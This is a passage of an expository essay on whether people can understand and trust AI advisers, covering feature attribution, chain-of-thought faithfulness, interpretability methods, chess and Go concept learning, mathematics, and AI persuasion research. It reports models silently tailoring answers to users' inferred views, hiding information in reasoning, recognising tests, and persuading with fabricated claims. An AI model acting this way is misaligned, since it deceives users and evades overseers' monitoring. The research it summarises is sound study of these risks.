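Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to the result. A popular version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's earnings among its members. To score an input, a program adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much the result changes when it adds that one, and averages the change over every possible order.

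Suppose that a system estimates the risk of pneumonia from two inputs, a shadow on the lung and the word "portable" on the X-ray.

| Inputs the system has | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Shadow only | 30% |
| Word only | 20% |
| Both | 80% |

The shadow adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after the word, so its Shapley value is the average, 40 points. The word adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its value is 30. Together the two values account for the whole rise from 10 to 80 per cent.

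A doctor would see a chart with a bar of 40 for the shadow and 30 for the word, and the second bar ought to be alarming. But the chart doesn't show how the system combines its inputs. Another system that always adds 40 points for a shadow and 30 for the word would produce the same chart for this patient. If the hospital removed the word from the image, that system's estimate would fall to 50 per cent, while the first system's would fall to 30 per cent. The chart is accurate for both systems, so the doctor can't use it to tell which one the hospital has bought.

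The scores also depend on how the software leaves an input out. Most systems can't run with a blank, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients, and a different choice of patients can give different scores. The number of possible combinations also doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs have 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, so the software usually estimates the scores.

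*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may keep labelling a text as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling. Yet deleting a comma can change its answer. Removing words is therefore an unreliable way to find out which ones a language model relied on.

Even exact Shapley scores wouldn't have helped Michael Redmond much with move 37. They would have shown him how much each stone on the board affected the choice, but not why.

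### Planting a hint

Written reasoning looks more promising, because a language model writes it before the answer and can draw on it. Researchers often test it by planting a hint in the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a multiple-choice version of this test. The model first answers a question without the hint. It then gets the same question with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its new reasoning mentions the professor. The switch is good but not conclusive evidence that the hint had an effect, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

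Models' explanations often do not report the real reasons for their answers. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models' written reasoning often rationalised answers that had other causes. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to newer models that reason at length before answering. These models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026).

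Unlike hints, which are artificial, a user's own opinions are a common influence on a model's answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions where a user's outlook might influence the answer, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The outlook appeared either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool. It was either stated plainly in a summary or left for the model to infer from emails or browsing history. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had been noncommittal without this information.

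In each condition, between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers followed the user's outlook. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the outlook. Every model recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the outlook. As a share of all cases, every model more often followed the outlook without recording the decision when the information came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most seven points.

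The exact rates depend on which AI model is used to judge the reasoning, but the pattern was the same with a second model. An AI adviser with access to a user's email could therefore infer their politics and slant its advice to match without any sign of this in its reasoning, which would make flattery much harder to catch.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable if "faithful" means accurate about the steps it includes, since reasoning that omits the professor's hint may still describe other steps correctly. But the hint may be the most important thing to know for someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

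Reasoning can pass a hint test and still be unfaithful in other ways. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes models that need to write something to reach an answer but work out the answer internally, while the words describe something else. Researchers look for this by altering or deleting parts of the reasoning and seeing whether the answers get worse. A model might also hide information in its choice of words, in which case its answers should get worse when researchers paraphrase the reasoning. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish results from a full set of these tests.

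Written reasoning may also be becoming less useful. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The model also had more control over what it wrote, and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. When a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, the steps it does write are weaker evidence of how it reached the answer. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor, though still legible. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models.

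Many users never see the full reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a company's summary of it may omit the hesitations and corrections that would have shown how confident to be in the answer, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

### Predicting the next answer

If an explanation gives a model's real criteria, it should help people predict how the model would answer a slightly different question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way on subjects including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In one task, the researchers gave a model a short description of a patient and asked it to predict whether the patient had heart disease and explain its answer. They then chose another patient who differed in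 one or two respects, such as age. Five AI models tried to predict the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the explanation corrects 10 of every 30 errors, a gain of one third. Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. Even the best explanations therefore left about 63 per cent of the errors uncorrected.

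A model's own explanations were more useful than those by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Models might have this knowledge without being able to observe their own workings. People can often predict what they would choose by imagining the situation, without knowing how their brains make the choice, and a model might do something similar.

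In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) judge the evidence for introspection to be insufficient. They re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to report on their internal states, and found that simple programs with access only to the input did about as well. They also tested whether models could tell when researchers had tampered with those states. The models often reported tampering when the only cause was an unusual prompt, so they may have been detecting that something was odd rather than identifying what had happened inside them. These criticisms concern other experiments and do not undermine Mayne and colleagues' practical result, because an explanation can help people predict a model regardless of where the model's knowledge of itself comes from.

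Some explanations make prediction worse. Depending on the model, between about 5 and 15 per cent led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, saying that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, although its stated principle implied that it would continue straight. Most of the misleading explanations didn't seem to conceal a bias of this kind. In the cases about income, for instance, they were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more common when sex or race did.

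Mayne and colleagues used AI models as predictors, so people might gain more or less from the same explanations. The test also can't distinguish a true explanation from a false one that leads to the same predictions. For example, Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which isn't how it computed the sum, but someone who believed this would still predict its answer correctly.

### Tracing a computation

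Researchers can look inside a model instead of relying on its own account. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word. In circuit tracing, researchers identify recognisable features in these activations and work out which of them influence which others. Anthropic's researchers used this approach to find the two paths that Claude follows when it adds.

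*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes another example, in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their diagram showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". To test this, they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had merely memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should have made little difference.

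Circuit tracing produces a diagram of features and arrows, which takes training to read. Researchers draw the diagram from a replacement model, trained to imitate the original using parts that people can interpret, so even a perfect diagram of the replacement could misdescribe the original. The California test provides some protection against this, because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. But tracing each question takes a lot of human work, so nobody could trace every piece of advice from a widely used system.

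A feature can also look important but have little effect on a model's answers. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completes sentences about one person giving something to another. Fifteen features responded strongly to particular names, and removing one of them somewhat reduced the model's confidence in that name. But when Munigety removed all fifteen, the model still chose the right name in 98 per cent of sentences. An explanation that cited those features would have described something real that the model could do without.

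### Putting internal states into words

A newer method describes activations in English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces it for general readers, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the details. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and describes it in words. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the words and tries to rebuild the activation. If *h* is the original list of numbers and *r* is the rebuilt one, training makes the average of

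‖*h* − *r*‖<sup>2</sup>

as small as possible. This is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the two lists.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor returned 0.8 and 0.6. The error would be 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 0.08. If that were the average error, and always guessing the average activation gave an average error of 0.4, the descriptions would capture 1 − 0.08/0.4, or 80 per cent, of the variation. Real activations have thousands of numbers. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in them.

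This objective does not require the words to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser writes ordinary English because the researchers first train it on summaries of text that Claude has written, and then penalise it for straying from that style.

The method produces a few short paragraphs describing a model's internal state at a single point in a text. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before Claude had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and rebuilt the activation from the edited description. They then pushed Claude's internal state in the direction of the change. About half the time, Claude ended the couplet with a word that fitted the edit, such as "mouse" or "house".

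The descriptions have also helped engineers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began. These references led Anthropic to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude gave 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and circuit tracing supported this.

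Alongside these successes, the descriptions contain many invented details. A description of the couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring points in the text. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm anything important by other means.

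*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. More than 75 per cent of the assertions in the autoencoders' descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. The unsupported assertions were not necessarily false, because a statement about a model's plans could be true without support in the text. But a separate AI model, given only the descriptions, correctly answered between 79 and 86 per cent of questions about the text. One passage gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of someone called Jonn Hart. The description correctly identified the subject as a person's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

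The training objective helps to explain this mixture. It rewards the verbaliser for a wrong name if that name helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation, which it can do by indicating that the passage is about a real name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of invention stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

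Readers can catch an invented name in a description by checking the text, but they have no such check for a claim about what a model is thinking. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, much as a fingerprint identifies a person without explaining anything they do. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised a test 16 per cent of the time, although its written reasoning never mentioned one. The figure for real conversations was below 1 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that such signs tended to become less common when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that this would also happen if the activation recorded only that the text looked artificial, without any belief about being tested. Either possibility could make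 the model's track record misleading if the model behaves differently as a result, but an explanation of its behaviour should identify which is right.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by rewarding the verbaliser for statements that another model could verify. They did this only briefly, at the end of training, because longer use made the descriptions vague. In another test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, saw 30 questions with a mark beside the right answer and then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When it got the last question wrong, a judge used the autoencoder's description to decide whether the mark was to blame. The judge's performance stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about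 what a model would have done without the mark. If so, descriptions of internal states may be a poor way to find out which of several possible influences changed a model's answer.

### Accounts too long or too foreign to follow

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the risks of this research. Better tools might narrow the gap for researchers without helping a doctor or a judge, who must also be able to use what the tools find.

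Li and colleagues treat two questions separately: whether written reasoning reflects the computation behind it, and whether a monitor can use it to detect mistakes. In one study, they gave three AI judges a model's analysis of possible security flaws in computer code, together with its reasoning and the correct answer. For one model, the judges' combined verdicts were right 42 per cent of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53 per cent. Across three models, the judges identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. There was some evidence, though not conclusive, that the stated reasoning reflected what was happening inside the model. The judges' failure isn't evidence against this, because it shows only that they couldn't recognise bad reasoning even when given the correct answer.

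People would have more trouble with an adviser whose reasoning went beyond their own. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to use. A language model can restate these explanations in plain words, but it may omit or invent causes, or read too much into the original. In Munigety's experiment, the full set of features captured 99.7 per cent of the variation in GPT-2's internal state, while the fifteen that matched names captured 31 per cent. Some of the rest may have had nothing to do with choosing a name, but a reader who looked only at the easily labelled features would have missed most of the variation, even for a small model completing a simple sentence.

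A full account of a large model's reasons for an answer would be very long. If an autoencoder wrote 200 words about each word of a 500-word answer, the descriptions would total 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. They would cover only one of the model's many layers and would miss some of what that layer contained.

Shortening an explanation does no harm when a few causes settle the decision. If a system refused a loan because the applicant had no income, the explanation can leave out everything else. But suppose an adviser recommends surgery over radiotherapy after weighing 1,000 small, equally important considerations, of which 530 favour surgery and 470 favour radiotherapy. A list of ten considerations in favour of surgery would be accurate, but so would a list of ten in favour of radiotherapy. Choosing ten at random would be fairer, but about three times in ten most of them would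 favour radiotherapy. The adviser could report the totals, but a doctor would have to go through all 1,000 considerations to check them.

Some considerations may also have no human name, such as the overall sense of a position that KataGo's developer thinks led to move 37. An explanation could call this "influence", Go players' word for the effect of stones at a distance, and Redmond would have followed it easily. But if the program's sense of a position differs from what players mean by influence, the explanation would have led him to expect different moves from the ones the program plays. A more exact explanation would have to use the program's own concepts, which he would have to learn first.

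## Whether people can learn what the system knows

If a field's experts can learn a system's concepts, insisting on reasons means turning down some good advice only until the experts catch up. If they can't, people have to give up either the reasons or the better results permanently. Only a few specialists would need to understand an AI adviser's reasoning. A patient could then rely on them as a holidaymaker relies on meteorologists, who can check one another's forecasts.

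### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

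AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the activations its network produced at each step of the chosen continuation with those from worse continuations it had rejected. They looked for a list of weights, one for each number in an activation, that would distinguish the chosen continuation from the rejected ones. They scored each position by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. For example, if an activation has only three numbers, (5, 2, 1) in the chosen continuation and (3, 2, 4) in a rejected one, the weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 5 and 3.

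The weights had to give the chosen continuation the higher score at every step, or the lower score if AlphaZero was avoiding something. Of the lists of weights that did this, Schut and colleagues took the one with the smallest total absolute weight, which leaves most of the weights at zero. Each list they selected defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and they treated that direction as a candidate concept.

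Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a candidate could be taught, they collected example positions for it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

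To test whether a candidate was new, the researchers tried to rebuild it from the activation patterns that grandmasters' games produce in the network, and then from those that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match. Of the remaining candidates, 27.1 per cent failed this test, so fewer than 20 in every 1,000 passed both tests.

### Four grandmasters

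Four grandmasters took part, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and an answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

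| Player | Right before study | Right after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and stayed the same on three. If studying had no effect and each change was equally likely to be up or down, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but it comes from four people, and no comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without studying. Some of the gain may have come from the second set being easier, or from players realising that they should look for strange moves. The players also had limited time, and Schut and colleagues think they might have learned more if they could have played out their own ideas against AlphaZero.

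In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero put the bishop further forward and retreated it to the grandmaster's square only after Black had advanced a pawn to drive it away. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which is normally a bad trade. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

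Anyone who plays chess can follow that account of a single puzzle. But Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common, and that their description may not fully capture it. The grandmaster seems to have learned something that nobody has put into words, much as KataGo's developer suspects professionals have done with move 37. A player with this skill could help oversee a chess program by noticing when it played badly, but still couldn't give the kind of reasons that a doctor owes a patient.

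Because of the filtering, the grandmasters also saw only concepts that another program had already learned, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Some of it may be beyond them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may have dropped information that the network no longer needs to choose a move.

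### What Go players learned

Go provides evidence on whether a whole profession can learn from AI. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. They measured how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would have given a 55 per cent chance and the player's move gave 52 per cent, the reduction was three percentage points.

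The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a player's first move that departed from all recorded games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, it was only 0.09 points worse.

Some of this was probably imitation. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, point out that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo's successor much more often since 2017, when such a program became public. But Shin and colleagues found several signs that players hadn't simply memorised the programs' moves:

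- About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.
- Players replied better when an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, which would have taken them outside any sequence they had memorised.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings. They are weaker evidence against imitation on a smaller scale, because a player can memorise a pattern for one corner and use it on an otherwise new board. They also can't distinguish a player who understands why a move is good from one whose intuition has improved through practice, since both would play better in unfamiliar positions.

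The timing of the improvement suggests that Go players learned from programs they could question about any position, rather than from records of AlphaGo's moves alone. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. From March 2016, players could study AlphaGo's games, but these showed only its moves. From October 2017, free programs such as Leela Zero let them enter any position and see the estimated chance of winning after each move, along with the continuation the program expected. Players improved only after the free programs appeared.

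Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from seeing an AI system's reasoning and not just its actions. But the free programs also gave players unlimited practice with immediate feedback on their own games, which may have mattered more. Players saw only numbers and likely continuations, so the result is weak evidence that explanations in words would help people learn.

Access to the programs seems to have caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Go players in the Korean army, who could not use the free programs, did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. It also summarises research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points per move in less than two years, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

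That plateau is far below the level of the programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another. With a gap of 1,285 points, the human's chance of winning a game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>1285/400</sup>)

or about 1 in 1,600. Professionals have learned part of what the programs know, and for the rest they still have to choose between following the program and following reasons.

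### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems faster than mathematicians could study the solutions. On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

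In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss the solution, simplify it and connect it with earlier work, until a textbook could present it to students. The medallists complain that companies often rush to announce AI solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods. They also warn that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to do this slower work.

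A written proof is easier to learn from than a Go move because every step is written out. But a reader can check that each step follows from the last, or have a computer check it, without seeing why the proof works or which part of it would help with another problem. Checking is enough for someone who needs only the theorem, but a reader who wants to learn from the proof gains very little until they find the idea behind it.

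Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will age badly. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Nguyen argues that the standard of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. It may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects one person to grasp a whole proof. But the comparison is incomplete, because people wrote the classification, so somebody understood each part from the start. When mathematicians begin interpreting an AI proof, there may be nobody who understands any of it.

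Nobody yet knows how long that takes for the largest AI proofs. OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations was less than three months old in early December, a short time by the standards the medallists describe. How long it takes will also depend on how many people keep the necessary skills. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh warned that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of understanding as they come to rely on AI.

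STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started to require evidence that authors understand their own results. It allows authors to use AI, but its organisers worry about authors who submit solutions to important problems and can't answer basic questions about them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out the rules for the 2027 meeting, which require a video for each paper in which an author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author presenting in person. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

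The rule makes it harder to submit a result that no author has studied. It is a weak test of understanding, because an author can use AI to organise the talk and nobody asks questions during a recording. Submissions still rose, from about 800 at each of the two previous meetings to 1,665 for STOC 2027. The organisers call the rules experiments, and they won't announce the accepted papers until February 2027.

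### Learning where nobody can mark the answers

Chess, Go and mathematics are unusually good fields for learning from a machine. The learners are experts, and they can find out quickly whether they have understood something by playing a game, consulting a much stronger program or checking a proof. A Go player can also make thousands of mistakes in practice without hurting anyone. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new concepts are easier to test there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

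Some of medicine resembles chess in this respect. Radiologists could study scans where a program flagged cancers they had not seen, check which ones a biopsy confirmed, and then test themselves on new scans. Doctors would find it much harder to learn to match a program's predictions about which patients will do better with surgery than with radiotherapy, because feedback on treatments is slow and partial.

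In policy and ethics, it is hard even to say what would count as having learned. A grandmaster's answer to a chess puzzle was marked correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This made sense only because AlphaZero had already proved much stronger than people. Suppose an AI adviser on organ allocation taught a hospital committee in the same way, and the members' decisions on new cases came to match its decisions. The members would have learned to judge as the adviser does, but their decisions would match just as well if it had taught them a mistake.

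## Whether skill at persuading goes with being right

If a hospital committee cannot check an adviser's recommendation or learn to judge cases for itself, it may have little to go on except whether the adviser's arguments are convincing. Being convinced is good evidence that the adviser is right only if the adviser convinces people much more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Supporters of debate expect this to be so, while people who distrust persuasive advisers expect the difference to shrink as advisers get better at arguing.

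### Better than champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who were good at persuading and had strong reasons to try. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best tenth of the 1,154 workers who had entered a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

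Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the ordinary workers raised agreement by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the models by about 13. The researchers estimated each person's effect separately and found no good evidence that any individual was more persuasive than the models.

In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation about the charity Save the Children and could then give it any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21 pence. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

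The models seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they improved by only one point, which could be chance. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of people and models, the average number of these claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

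A developer could therefore make an adviser less persuasive by making it brief, but its advice would then come with fewer reasons. Participants rated the brief models about 12 points lower out of 100, both for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants had learned from them.

These experiments show how persuasive AI can be, but not whether it is more persuasive when it argues for what is true. The policies had no agreed right answer, and the people and the models all argued for the same side on each policy.

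### How much survives outside the laboratory

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, followed people for only a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect remained.

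The conditions were also unusually favourable to persuasion. Participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and a typical conversation in the 2026 attitude experiments lasted 14 minutes. Both research teams doubt that many people would give a political chatbot that much attention in ordinary life. AI text can have much less effect without a conversation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 people in the United States read short texts on ten political questions. Texts by GPT-4 changed their attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

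These doubts apply more to political campaigns than to advisers. A campaign has to reach people who aren't interested, whereas someone who asks an adviser about a treatment wants to read the answer. They may also act on it within days, before the effect has worn off. The participants were also talking to strangers, while many people consult the same assistant every day. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

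### More claims and more false ones

The 2025 study in *Science* examined what makes a model persuasive, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues told each model which position to argue for and gave it one of several strategies. They then used a language model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

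Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. They used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies each time the persuading model responded. This raised the effect of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from 2024.

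About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about two points in the open models.

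The evidence is mostly against the idea that false claims persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The researchers lean towards seeing the false claims as a by-product, since a model pushed to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones.

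The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. The average combination produced about six, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. A conversation with one of the most persuasive combinations would therefore contain more than three times as many accurate claims as average, but about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

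Listeners seem unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the 2026 experiments, whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. An adviser that is free to invent claims can therefore produce as many as it needs for either side. The side with more real evidence has an advantage only if something stops the adviser from inventing claims.

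### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Over four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always defending the correct position.

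When allowed to lie, the models could either raise or lower people's belief in a theory. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against one. The standard version raised it by 11.9 and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant for either version, and in both experiments people rated the arguments for the theories more highly. Arguing for the truth produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory lowered their belief by at least 40 points, while 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one raised theirs by that much.

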